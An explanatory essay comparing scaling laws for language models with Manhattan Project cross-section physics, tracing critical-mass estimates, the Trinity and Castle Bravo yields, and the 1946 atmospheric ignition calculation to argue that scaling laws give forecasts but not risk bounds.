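# Scaling laws as predictive theory, compared with nuclear cross-section physics

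## Cross-sections, scaling laws and risk bounds explained

In machine learning, a scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error, or its score on some test, to the size of the model, its training data or the computing power used to train it. Developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) train a series of small models, fit a formula to the results, and use it to forecast how a much larger model will perform before they pay to train it. The forecasts work well for the model's average error at predicting text but much less well for what the model will be able to do.

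Nuclear physicists in the 1940s had a similar problem. They could not test an atomic bomb before building one, so they measured how readily neutrons react with atomic nuclei, a quantity called the cross-section. They used these measurements to calculate what they needed to know, such as how much uranium a bomb required. Could researchers use scaling laws in the same way to calculate the harm that a future AI model might do, and in particular an upper limit on that harm?

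Not all of the wartime and post-war nuclear calculations rested on measured cross-sections. Physicists did use measured values to work out critical masses (the smallest amount of uranium or plutonium that sustains a chain reaction) and explosive yields, and later checked the results by experiment. But the calculation people usually bring up when they talk about AI risk is whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) recounts that there was no measured fusion cross-section for this calculation, so the physicists used a deliberately exaggerated value.

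### Targets and projectiles

A blindfolded person throws darts at a board with coins glued to it at random. The chance that a dart hits a coin is the total area of the coins divided by the area of the board. Someone who cannot see the coins but knows how many there are can count the hits and work out how big each coin must be.

Physicists do the same with nuclei. They fire particles at a sample, count the reactions, and work out the area that each nucleus would need to have if a reaction simply meant a hit. That area is the cross-section. IN2P3's *Cross section or the interaction probability of a particle*, a page from the French national institute for nuclear and particle physics, describes it as the apparent size of the target. The usual unit is the barn, 10^-24 square centimetres, which is roughly the real cross-sectional area of a middle-sized nucleus. (The name is a wartime joke. By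 nuclear standards, its inventors explained in a passage that Symmetry's *Hitting the broad side of a classified barn* reprints, such an area was "really as big as a barn".)

A nucleus's cross-section can differ enormously from its real size. Cadmium-113 has a cross-section of 20,600 barns for capturing very slow neutrons, according to IN2P3, while cross-sections for low-energy neutrinos from the sun are around a billionth of a millionth of a barn. A nucleus also has a separate cross-section for each thing that can happen to it. A neutron may split it (fission), bounce off it (scattering) or stick to it (capture), and the probability of each changes with the neutron's energy. The US Department of Energy's *Cross Section*, part of an online history of the Manhattan Project, gives the case that mattered most in wartime. Uranium-235 has a larger fission cross-section for slow neutrons than for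 fast ones, so bomb designers needed values across a wide range of speeds, which they could not have worked out from the size of the nucleus.

The exact definition uses a thin plate, thin enough that no nucleus hides behind another. In the form that DoITPoMS's *Cross-Sections*, a University of Cambridge teaching page, sets out, the chance that a neutron reacts on its way through is

chance of a reaction = n × t × σ

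where n is the number of nuclei per unit volume, t is the thickness of the plate and σ (sigma) is the cross-section. Take a plate of uranium-235 metal one millimetre thick. A cubic centimetre holds about 4.9 × 10^22 nuclei, and the best modern value for the fast-neutron fission cross-section is 1.2 barns, according to Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project & Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*. Multiplying the three numbers gives about 0.006, so roughly six fast neutrons in a thousand cause a fission on the way through.

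The reaction rate follows from the same picture. In one second a neutron of speed v travels a distance v, which replaces the thickness t. The expected number of reactions per second is therefore n × σ × v, or density times cross-section times speed. A neutron with an energy of one million electronvolts moves at about 14,000 kilometres a second, so inside a large block of uranium-235 it would take on average about 12 billionths of a second to cause a fission, if nothing else happened to it first. In a hot gas the particles have many different speeds, and physicists average the product of σ and v over all of them. Most of what follows on the nuclear side uses n × σ × v to compare the rate at which reactions release energy or neutrons with the rate at which other processes remove them. The outcome depends on which rate is larger.

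### What a language model's loss measures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its parameters (the numbers inside the network, often many billions) so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next.

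*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines the loss at each position as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of one half gives 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. The pretraining loss is the average over a long stretch of text that the model has not trained on. Researchers often convert it into perplexity by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, the same as if the model were always choosing between seven equally likely tokens. Both numbers depend on how text is split into tokens, so Jurafsky and Martin advise comparing perplexities only between models that share a tokenizer.

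Compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For each token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, and the pass that works out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

### The loss law

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, and fitted their final losses with the formula

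L(N,D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the most widely used form of scaling law. L is the pretraining loss, and A, B, E, a and b are fitted constants.

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data. Hoffmann and colleagues identify it with the inherent unpredictability of text, since even perfect prediction cannot determine for certain which word a writer will choose next. The term A/N^a is the loss added by the model's finite size, because a network with N parameters can represent only so much, however well it is trained. The term B/D^b is the loss added by finite training, because training covers only D tokens and takes a limited number of steps towards the best parameter settings.

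With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, the law reads

L(N,D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

For a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of the paper's largest test, the size penalty is about 0.08 and the data penalty about 0.16, bringing the total loss to about 1.94. Because the exponents are small, halving the size penalty takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the data penalty takes about twelve times as much text. These factors are the same at every scale, which makes the relation a power law and is why a fit to small models can help predict the loss of large ones.

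A cross-section is a property of the nucleus. The fission cross-section of uranium-235 at a given energy is the same in a Liverpool cyclotron laboratory and in a bomb, so a value measured in the laboratory also applies to the bomb. The constants a and b in a scaling law depend on the training recipe and can change when the recipe does. For this reason, Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) put "laws" in quotation marks in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, a review written for physicists. They note that the exponent can depend on how developers process the data before training, and on whether the network learns new internal features during training or mostly reuses its initial ones. They add that the form of the law may itself be an artefact of overly constrained fits. Developers can still use the formula within one recipe.

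### From loss to tasks

People care about downstream performance, meaning a model's score on a specific task such as translation or answering exam questions, and rarely about pretraining loss for its own sake. A common test is MMLU, a set of 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from medicine to mathematics, scored by the share of correct answers.

A lower loss usually goes with better scores, but the loss is an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have no bearing on any particular task. A model could lower its average loss by getting slightly better at punctuation and common phrases without improving at chemistry. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how the loss can follow a smooth curve as models grow, while one task improves steadily, another levels off and a third gets worse. Some abilities, which researchers call emergent, are absent in small models and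 appear without warning in large ones. This is a concern for anyone who hopes to foresee harm.

### Forecasts, bounds and explanations

Suppose someone has driven to the same airport two hundred times and recorded how long each trip took. The average is 40 minutes, and nearly every trip fell within ten minutes of that. This gives an excellent forecast for tomorrow, with a best estimate and an error. It doesn't give an upper limit on how long tomorrow's drive could take, because the road was open for all two hundred trips. Data from another two hundred ordinary days would make the average more precise but still wouldn't provide that limit.

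Now suppose that the airport is 20 kilometres away and that the driver is prepared to abandon the car after an hour and walk. At five kilometres an hour, he arrives within five hours, however bad the traffic is. Five hours is a bound on the journey time, but a very poor forecast of it. The bound is calculated from the distance and the walking speed, without using the two hundred recorded trips, and it holds only if the road stays passable on foot.

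Why the drive takes 40 minutes and not 25 is another separate question. Perhaps two sets of traffic lights are badly timed. The driver can forecast well without knowing this, but an explanation would help him judge when the forecast will stop working, for instance after the council retimes the lights.

Scaling laws are forecasts in this sense, but for years they lacked an explanation. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) state in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that no earlier theory could predict the exponents for any modern language model trained on real text. They offer one that does, for the case where data is the limiting factor.

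Reporting error ranges with a fit does not make the fit a bound either. Hoffmann and colleagues used three methods to estimate how quickly the best model size should grow with compute. The first gave an exponent of 0.50, with a range of 0.488 to 0.502. The third gave 0.46, well outside that range. The methods could disagree this much without anyone having made a mistake, because the range came from repeating the fit on random samples of the same data. It measured how much the answer depended on the sample, not how much it depended on the method of analysis.

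A risk bound is an upper limit on the probability or size of a harm, and it must be stated with its assumptions and confidence level. For example, an analyst might conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a certain accident has less than a one-in-a-million chance of happening in a year, provided that two named safeguards work independently.

The one constant in the loss law that looks like a limit is the irreducible loss E, a floor under the model's prediction error, extrapolated from models that had not reached it. E doesn't help here because nobody knows what a model that reached it could do.

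In these terms, the critical-mass and yield calculations were forecasts, and the atmospheric ignition calculation was an attempt at a bound. Both kinds of calculation used an equation that led from the inputs to the quantity that mattered, which scaling laws so far lack. Chadwick writes that by April 1943 the physicists at Los Alamos had a simple formula for calculating critical mass from nuclear constants. They could therefore work out how much an error in a cross-section would change the answer, and decide which measurements were worth improving. There is no accepted formula for calculating the probability of harm from a pretraining loss. Harm depends on the model's abilities, what it does with them once people are using it, and how well anyone is protected against the results. A developer may forecast the next model's loss to within one per cent and still not know how large an error that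 one per cent would cause in an estimate of the damage the model could do.

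## Calculations from measured cross-sections, checked against experiments

Each fission of a uranium-235 nucleus releases two or three neutrons. Some of them split other nuclei and others escape through the surface of the metal. A larger sphere has less surface per kilogram, so a smaller share of neutrons escapes, and at the critical mass fission produces neutrons as fast as they are lost. A bare critical mass is one with nothing around the metal to send escaping neutrons back.

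A bare critical sphere of pure uranium-235 has a radius of about nine centimetres, and Chadwick gives 17 centimetres as the average distance a neutron travels before it causes a fission. Few neutrons fly straight out of the sphere, because about every four centimetres a neutron has a collision that stops or deflects it. The resulting zigzag path keeps it inside the metal longer than a straight path would. Transport theory is the mathematics of these paths. The version used at Los Alamos in 1943 needed the density of the metal and three nuclear quantities: the fission cross-section, the average number of neutrons per fission, and a cross-section for all the collisions that stop or deflect a neutron.

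Physicists could measure each of the three on a speck of material. The first nuclear measurement at Los Alamos, in the summer of 1943, used 142 millionths of a gram of plutonium. It was a component measurement, meaning that it measured one input to a calculation. A whole-system measurement, in this case of the critical mass itself, took kilograms of metal, which Los Alamos could not spare until late 1944. For most of the war, physicists could find out how much uranium a bomb would need only by calculating it from component measurements.

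### From 0.6 kilograms to 60

Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls made the first estimate of the critical mass of uranium-235 in March 1940. Their figure was 0.6 kilograms, and the modern value is 46.4 kilograms.

Frisch and Peierls's main mistake was to take the fission cross-section for fast neutrons as 10 barns, about eight times too large. Chadwick suspects they were influenced by a Paris measurement of 10 to 11 barns, which was for natural uranium and covered every kind of collision, not only fission. Merle Tuve in Washington had published a measurement in 1939 that implied a less misleading figure, about 0.4 barns, and it appeared in a famous paper on fission that they knew.

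An eightfold error in one input and a twofold error in the cross-section for all collisions made the calculated critical mass nearly eighty times too small. Cross-sections determine how far a neutron travels between collisions. The critical radius is proportional to that distance, and the mass is proportional to the cube of the radius. Halving every cross-section would therefore double the critical radius and make the critical mass eight times as large.

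James Chadwick, Britain's leading nuclear physicist (not the author of the 2021 history), noticed the conflict with Tuve's result and set up measurements at Liverpool's cyclotron. By the summer of 1941, a British government committee, MAUD, gave two figures for the critical mass: 9 kilograms as "most likely" and 43 kilograms as "pessimistic". The pessimistic figure was nearly right. That November, an American committee gave only a range of 2 to 100 kilograms.

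At the first Los Alamos conference, in April 1943, Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, put the figure at 60 kilograms. He also showed that a simpler version of the theory gave 200 kilograms from the same measurements. The simpler version is accurate only for objects much larger than the distance between collisions, which a sphere of this size is not. The choice of theory alone therefore changed the result by more than a factor of three. There was probably an arithmetic error too, since Chadwick got 77 kilograms from Oppenheimer's stated formula and inputs.

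Chadwick found only one estimate from the time with an error range, a memorandum of March 1943 in which Richard Tolman gave 30 kilograms, plus or minus 15. In 2021, Chadwick used the uncertainty in the inputs at the time to calculate a range for Oppenheimer's figure of 60 kilograms, and got plus 210 or minus 33. On the evidence available in April 1943, the critical mass could have been anything from 27 to 270 kilograms.

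### Errors that grew and errors that cancelled

The number of neutrons released per fission matters more than any other input. In the autumn of 1943 Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, reported a new measurement that lowered this number for uranium-235 from 2.2 to 2.0. Oppenheimer wrote to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that the change meant 40 per cent more material would be needed.

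One neutron from each fission has to cause the next fission, so only the surplus above one can make up for neutrons that escape. A fall from 2.2 to 2.0 neutrons per fission is a loss of 9 per cent, but it cuts the surplus from 1.2 to 1.0, a loss of 17 per cent. The critical radius has to grow to compensate, and the critical mass grows as the cube of the radius. Because of Fermi's reputation, his colleagues adopted the new number at once, for plutonium as well as uranium, and by October Hans Bethe, who led the theorists, was calculating a critical mass of 83 kilograms. The modern value for fast neutrons is 2.57, so the revision was in the wrong direction.

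An error in one measurement could also spread to others. Physicists at Los Alamos found it easier to compare plutonium with uranium-235 than to measure plutonium on its own, and their comparisons were accurate. In August 1943 they found that plutonium's fission cross-section for one source of fast neutrons was 1.57 times that of uranium-235, close to the modern ratio of 1.55. But to get the plutonium cross-section in barns, they had to multiply this ratio by the uranium-235 value then in use, which was about 30 per cent too high, so the plutonium value was too high by the same proportion.

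The uranium value was too high because some neutrons bounced off the surrounding equipment, lost speed and still reached the sample. Slower neutrons split uranium-235 more readily, so the detectors counted too many fissions. Repeating the experiment would not have revealed the error. In October 1944 one Los Alamos group estimated that it knew the cross-section to within 5 to 10 per cent for neutrons of between 0.2 and 2 million electronvolts. Its value was 6 per cent too high at 1.5 million electronvolts, but 25 per cent too high at 0.5 million.

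Despite the many errors behind it, Oppenheimer's estimate of 60 kilograms was only about 30 per cent above the modern value, and very close to what theorists calculated two years later from far better data. Chadwick attributes this to luck. The 1943 fission cross-section was too large, which lowered the calculated critical mass, and the number of neutrons per fission was too small, which raised it.

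If modern values in the 1943 formula are replaced with Oppenheimer's one at a time, his fission cross-section lowers the calculated critical mass by about a third, and his neutron number raises it by about 80 per cent. Together they raise it by only about a fifth, because the errors partly cancel. Correcting only the cross-section would have made the result less accurate, at around 100 kilograms. Agreement between a calculation and the right answer is therefore weak evidence that the inputs are right, especially when there is only one answer to compare.

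By the spring of 1945, physicists had reduced the uncertainty in the fission cross-section from 25–50 per cent or more to 5–10 per cent, and the uncertainty in the neutron number from about 15 per cent to a few per cent. The calculated critical mass was now 66 kilograms, with an uncertainty that Chadwick later put at plus or minus 14 kilograms. This was 43 per cent too high, slightly worse than the 1943 figure, which had benefited from luck.

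The formula accounts for nearly half of the remaining error. With today's best nuclear data it still gives 55 kilograms, because it treats all neutrons as having the same energy. The range of plus or minus 14 kilograms, from 52 to 80, reflects only the uncertainty in the data. It excludes the true value, which the enormous range for 1943 had included. Because the physicists had greatly reduced the errors they knew about, the formula's own error made up a much larger share of the total.

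### Measuring the critical mass itself

Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at Los Alamos in 1943, warned that critical masses "will have to be determined by actual test". The tests began in late 1944, when enriched uranium started to arrive in useful amounts. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) reconstructs them from the original reports.

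The experimenters exposed a uranium sphere to a neutron source, counted the neutrons, and divided by the count from the source alone. This ratio, called the multiplication, is only slightly above one for a small sphere and grows without limit as the sphere approaches the critical mass, so its reciprocal falls towards zero. The experimenters plotted the reciprocal for larger and larger spheres and extended the line to zero to estimate the critical mass without reaching it. Fermi had used the same method in Chicago in 1942 to predict when his reactor would start.

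The spheres ranged from about half a kilogram to about 15 kilograms, less than a third of the bare critical mass. Estimates from the smallest spheres were widely scattered, but they converged as the spheres got larger. Hutchinson and colleagues found no bare critical mass derived from these readings in the wartime reports they consulted, and in 2021 they derived one themselves. Relying on the largest spheres, they got 50.8 kilograms, plus or minus 2.5. That is 9 per cent above the modern value, while the calculation from components in the same year was 43 per cent above it.

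Like a scaling law, this method extrapolated from small objects to a large one. But the physicists knew from theory that the line had to reach zero at the critical mass, whereas a developer who extends a loss curve knows of no comparable point that the curve must pass through. The physicists could also add metal a little at a time and watch the estimate improve.

Approaching the critical mass was dangerous. Los Alamos had four accidents with critical assemblies in 1945 and 1946, and the physicists Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin each died from one of them. Hutchinson and colleagues point out that nobody at the time could accurately calculate the critical point of such complicated arrangements. After Slotin's death, the laboratory moved the experiments to a separate site, where operators worked by remote control and had to predict each critical point from measurements made safely below it.

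In 1951 Los Alamos built a bare sphere of enriched uranium, called Godiva, that reached the critical point. Chadwick estimates that this one experiment determines the critical mass about ten times more accurately than modern component data do. Without it, the best computer calculation would be uncertain by 1.7 kilograms. Even the modern figure of 46.4 kilograms depends partly on Godiva, because the compilers of the standard component data adjusted them to match the experiment.

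Physicists still check cross-sections against experiments. *ENDF/B-VIII.1* (2025), which documents a recent release of the American nuclear data library, compares new cross-sections for copper with direct measurements and with the behaviour of critical assemblies that contain copper. Cross-sections can agree with the direct measurements, within their errors, and still lead to wrong predictions for an assembly.

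The component measurements were still worth making because most of the design work at Los Alamos took place before there was enough metal for any other kind of measurement. Cross-sections can also be used for any shape or mixture of materials, whereas the critical mass of one sphere applies only to that sphere. In 1944 Emilio Segrè's measurements for the component programme also showed that plutonium made in a reactor gave off neutrons spontaneously at five times the expected rate, which no critical-mass calculation would have revealed. This finding forced the laboratory to abandon its first plutonium bomb design.

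### How large was the Trinity explosion?

A bomb's yield, the energy it releases, is harder to calculate than a critical mass because it depends on how far the chain reaction gets before the explosion blows the material apart. That depends on the behaviour of metals at extreme pressures and temperatures as well as on cross-sections. Physicists state yields in kilotons, each equal to the energy of a thousand tons of TNT.

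Los Alamos trusted its simpler uranium bomb enough to use it on Hiroshima without a full test, but not its plutonium bomb, which it tested at Trinity on 16 July 1945. Kenneth Bainbridge, who directed the test, explained that there was an "enormous step from the differential and integral experiments, and theory, to a practical gadget". Differential experiments measure components, and integral experiments measure whole systems. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) quotes him and describes how little agreement there was about what would happen.

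Norman Ramsey, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, reportedly bet at one point on a yield of zero. Two days before the test, a rehearsal with no plutonium seemed to show that the bomb would fail. Bethe rechecked the data over the following hours and concluded that the bomb would most likely work. George Kistiakowsky, who ran the explosives work, then offered Oppenheimer a month's salary against ten dollars that his part of the bomb would succeed. The laboratory had also bought a 214-ton steel vessel to save the plutonium if there was no nuclear explosion, but had dropped that plan by March. The first measurement of the yield, about 18 kilotons, was higher than many people had expected.

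Fermi had his own estimate within a minute of the explosion. He dropped small pieces of paper as the blast wave passed, saw them move about two and a half metres, and put the yield at 10 kilotons. In *Fermi at Trinity*, Katz (2021) tries to work out how he did it. A simple theory of weak blast waves, available since 1944, gives roughly Fermi's answer when applied to the paper's movement. The most detailed numerical calculation of the period, run on early IBM machines, would have given him an impossible 90 kilotons. Katz suspects that errors in the numerical method made the computed blast lose energy too quickly.

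The British physicist G. I. Taylor later used the growth of the fireball to estimate the yield at 16.8 kilotons. *Revisiting Taylor and the Trinity Test* (2024) lists this figure among the early estimates.

The official yield of the 1945 Trinity nuclear test is 21 kilotons, but the true value remained uncertain by about 20 per cent for 75 years. Chemists in 1945 measured the leftover plutonium and the fission products in the debris, and used their ratio to work out what share of the plutonium had reacted. This required samples with the same proportions of the two as the whole explosion, but different substances condense out of a fireball at different times, so the answer varied from sample to sample. *A New Assessment Statement for the Trinity Nuclear Test, 75 Years Later* (Selby, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) traces the official figure to a Los Alamos chemist who adjusted the old result in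 1963 using data from two later tests in the Pacific.

The fission products best suited to measuring the yield of the Trinity test had decayed within months. Selby and colleagues recovered the information by measuring the stable atoms they had turned into. These atoms change the natural mix of isotopes in trinitite, the glass that the explosion made from desert sand, by a few hundredths of a per cent. The group obtained a yield of 24.8 ± 2 kilotons from 13 samples.

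Norman, Thomas and Guillaumon (2026), in *Reinvestigation of the Yield of the Trinity Device*, got a much lower yield of 9.1 ± 4.5 kilotons. They measured gamma rays from caesium-137 and plutonium in four pieces of trinitite bought from a dealer. They take this as the yield of the plutonium core alone, because the uranium around the core produced part of the energy but would have left little caesium-137. An earlier analysis attributes about 14.5 of the official 21 kilotons to the core.

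Even on that reading the result is low, since its range stops at 13.6 kilotons. The likely reason is that Norman and colleagues assumed the glass retained the same fraction of the caesium as of the plutonium, although caesium is far more volatile. They say this undoubtedly makes the yield too small. Two older studies that also relied on caesium arrived at 13 and 40 kilotons. The 2021 value is better founded, because Selby and colleagues used fission products that condense together with plutonium. Since the measured yield has itself moved by more than 10 per cent, nobody can say that a wartime forecast was right to within 10 per cent.

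### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory puts the forecast yield at 6 to 7 megatons (millions of tons of TNT), but the actual yield was 15 megatons. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

Accounts of the test usually attribute the miscalculation to an overlooked cross-section. The bomb's fuel contained two isotopes of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it can produce tritium, a heavy kind of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers supposedly forgot that energetic neutrons also make tritium from lithium-7, and so left a large part of the fuel out of their calculations. Versions of this story appear in popular histories and in internal Los Alamos documents,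 and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* also attributes the miscalculation to the unexpectedly large contribution of the lithium fuel.

The record of measurements makes the story plausible. A Los Alamos paper published in the month of the test gave an estimate of 0.05 barns for the cross-section of one route from lithium-7 to tritium. By July the laboratory had a figure of 0.325 barns for the whole process, more than six times as large and close to the modern value of 0.302 barns.

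Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, nevertheless call the explanation false. They report that calculations with modern codes at Los Alamos, where both work, show lithium-7 adding little to Bravo's yield. Because this contradicted what everyone had been saying, they asked Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory to check, and its codes gave similar results. The designers did treat lithium-7 very crudely, but correcting that would not have doubled their forecast.

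Their paper gives the result of the calculations but not the steps, so outside readers cannot check them. Agreement between two weapons laboratories is still better evidence than a story handed down without a calculation. Bates and Chadwick can only speculate about the real cause. They suggest that the designers may have had poor equations of state, which describe how a material's pressure depends on its density and temperature, and add that the true reason may never be known.

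If Bates and Chadwick are right, the lithium input was wrong but hardly affected the forecast, and the factor of two came from some other part of the calculation. The lithium story had implied that correcting this one input would have fixed the forecast. A list of well-measured cross-sections would not have warned the designers, because it does not show what else the calculation needs or how accurately it needs it.

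Experiments on the whole system exposed errors of this kind, even when nobody could identify the cause. Physicists could approach a critical mass in small steps and stop before the dangerous point. To check a predicted yield, they had to set off the bomb, and at Bikini the error harmed other people. They could not use either method to find out whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, because a test that did so would have killed everyone.

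## The atmospheric ignition calculation, made without a measured cross-section

The physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a small meeting of theorists in Berkeley in the summer of 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If a bomb heated the surrounding air enough to start this reaction, the energy might heat the next layer of air, and so on until the whole atmosphere had burned.

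The calculation that people cite today came four years later. In August 1946, a year after the Trinity test, Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin completed a classified Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). They reasoned that burning can spread only if newly heated air gains energy from nuclear reactions faster than it loses energy. They called the rate of loss divided by the rate of gain the safety factor. If it is above 1, the air cools and the burning dies out. They set out to show that it stays above 1 at every temperature, so that it would not matter how hot a bomb could make the air.

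### Energy gained from nitrogen

The reaction rate is density times cross-section times speed. Physicists knew the density of air and could calculate the speed of the nuclei from the temperature, but nobody had measured the cross-section for reactions between nitrogen nuclei. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller therefore used the geometric size of the nuclei, about 2 barns, and assumed that every collision caused a reaction. They described this as a policy of "exaggerating the dangers at any point which appears at all questionable".

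A nucleus can have a cross-section much larger than its physical size, as cadmium-113 does for slow neutrons, which behave like waves much wider than a nucleus. Nitrogen nuclei at billions of degrees are heavy and fast, so their wavelengths are much smaller than the nuclei themselves, and they practically have to touch to react. At lower temperatures their electric charges keep them apart, and reactions become rarer. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" also includes a less extreme version of the calculation, in which the cross-section falls at low energies as George Gamow's theory of nuclear collisions predicts. The two versions agree at very high temperatures, where the danger was greatest.

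They also exaggerated the energy per reaction. They assumed that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, as in the worst case, where two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). Two nitrogen nuclei can also merge into silicon and release more energy, but they rarely do, and that energy leaves as gamma rays, which would not keep the air hot.

Physicists often state very high temperatures as energies, and 10 million electronvolts corresponds to about 116 billion degrees. At that temperature two nitrogen nuclei approach each other at about 19,000 kilometres a second on average, and a cubic centimetre of ordinary air holds about 4 × 10^19 of them. Multiplying density, cross-section and speed gives 150,000 reactions a second for each nucleus. Since each reaction uses up two nuclei, the energy gain is about 1.3 trillion electronvolts per nucleus per second.

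### Energy lost as radiation

In air this hot, the electrons have broken free of their atoms. Nuclei pass energy to the electrons in collisions, and an electron emits X-rays when a nucleus deflects it, a process called bremsstrahlung. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry energy out of the hot region.

The rate of energy loss depends on the temperature of the electrons, which is much lower than that of the nuclei. Hotter electrons radiate more energy but take up energy from the nuclei more slowly. So for any temperature of the nuclei, there is one electron temperature at which the electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it. The calculation solves for that temperature and uses it to find the loss.

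The loss exceeded the gain at every temperature. The safety factor fell as the air got hotter, however, and reached its lowest value of about 1.6 just above 10 million electronvolts. (The body of the report also mentions a margin of about 2.5, but the summary uses the lower figure.)

The safety factor is only 1.6, but that already includes the exaggerations. The gain is proportional to the cross-section, so if the true cross-section were one tenth of the assumed value, or 0.2 barns, the safety factor would be 16. The cross-section would have to be 3.2 barns, 60 per cent more than the nuclei's full size, to bring the factor down to 1. Air density makes no difference, because denser air reacts and radiates faster in the same proportion.

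The calculation was more exposed to errors in the energy loss, which had not been deliberately understated to the same degree as the gain had been exaggerated. With that exaggerated gain, the safety factor would fall just below 1 if electrons radiated 40 per cent less energy than calculated. But the loss estimate relied on the theory of electric forces, which physicists understood far better than nuclear reactions.

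### How much air a bomb would have to heat

The alpha particle carries most of the energy from the magnesium reaction and travels about 57 metres through the hot air before giving it up. In a much smaller fireball, the alpha particles would escape with the energy, so a bomb would have to heat a sphere of air about 57 metres in radius. That sphere contains about 4 × 10^31 nuclei, and heating them all to 10 million electronvolts would take more than 20,000 megatons, about a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. Heating the electrons would take still more, and the authors estimated that at most 1 per cent of a fission bomb's energy would go into heating the air in this way.

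If the nitrogen turns into oxygen and carbon instead, these heavier nuclei stop within about 7 metres, so a bomb would have to heat only about 1/500 as much air, which takes around 40 megatons. But this reaction releases only about 10.5 million electronvolts, which raises the lowest safety factor to about 2.7.

In 1961 the Soviet Union exploded a 50-megaton bomb. Only part of its energy could have gone into the nearby air, but the argument that no bomb was big enough to ignite the atmosphere clearly got weaker as bombs grew. The energy balance did not depend on the size of the bomb, because the safety factor stayed above 1 however hot the air became.

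A larger fireball also loses energy in another way. X-rays crossing a large volume of hot air collide with electrons and, on average, gain energy from them. This is the reverse of the Compton effect, in which X-rays lose energy to electrons at rest. In air at normal density, an X-ray travels some 40 metres or more between such collisions, so a small fireball loses its radiation before the effect matters. As the fireball grows, the X-rays carry away more of the electrons' energy. The authors expected this to stop any burning within a few hundred metres, a short distance compared with the depth of the atmosphere.

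### Why this was a bound

The physicists could calculate a limit without a measured value for the most important input, the reaction cross-section. The first reason is that an inequality linked the inputs to the harm. Air cannot keep burning if it loses energy faster than it gains it, so they could rule out a self-sustaining fire by showing that losses exceeded gains, without forecasting how the explosion would develop.

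They also had a physical upper limit for the unknown cross-section. They derived the 2 barns from the size of the nuclei and the way fast nuclei collide, rather than from a trend in earlier data or an expert's pessimistic guess. And they knew in which direction most of their simplifications were wrong. Too large a cross-section, too much energy per reaction and the assumption that all of the energy stays in the hot air each make ignition look easier than it is, so these errors add to the margin. In Oppenheimer's critical-mass estimate, some errors raised the result and others lowered it, and they happened to cancel.

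Finally, they could compare the ceiling with measurements of related reactions. Experimenters had already fired neutrons and alpha particles at nitrogen, and the highest peaks in those cross-sections were about an eighth of a barn, one-sixteenth of the 2-barn ceiling. This could not prove that two nitrogen nuclei behave the same way, but a much larger value would have been a warning. They also used these results to argue that the products of the first reactions would not add much by reacting with more nitrogen.

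The inequality in "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" applied only to the kind of burning the paper described. The paper mentions a "distant possibility that some other less simple mode of burning may maintain itself". It also warns that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause a worldwide catastrophe through shock and radioactive contamination. The inequality put no limit on those harms, and fallout from the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test later injured bystanders.

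Wiescher and Langanke point out that the analysis left out the reaction in which neutrons turn atmospheric nitrogen into carbon-14. This reaction could not have set the atmosphere on fire, but by the 1960s neutrons from nuclear tests had doubled the proportion of carbon-14 in the atmosphere.

The report ends with a call for more work, because the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Kammen, Shlyakhter and Wilson (1994), in *What Is the Risk of the Impossible?*, treat this as ordinary scientific caution and criticise two later writers who took it as a sign of significant risk. They are right that the call doesn't imply a risk of any particular size. But the need for more work was real, since the most important number in the calculation was an assumption and the United States later built an accelerator to measure it.

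### What physicists knew before Trinity

A report from 1946 cannot show what anyone knew in July 1945. For that, historians depend on recollections and a few documents.

Oppenheimer took Teller's idea seriously enough in 1942 to travel by train to Michigan to see Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory responsible for plutonium production. According to Compton's memoir, they concluded that they needed further experiments. Meanwhile, Bethe had looked at the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", as he told Horgan in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. He said Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Konopinski then did much better calculations at Los Alamos, and by Bethe's account the matter was absolutely clear before the test. Bethe said he didn't think about it while watching the explosion, but worried that a component he had helped design would fail.

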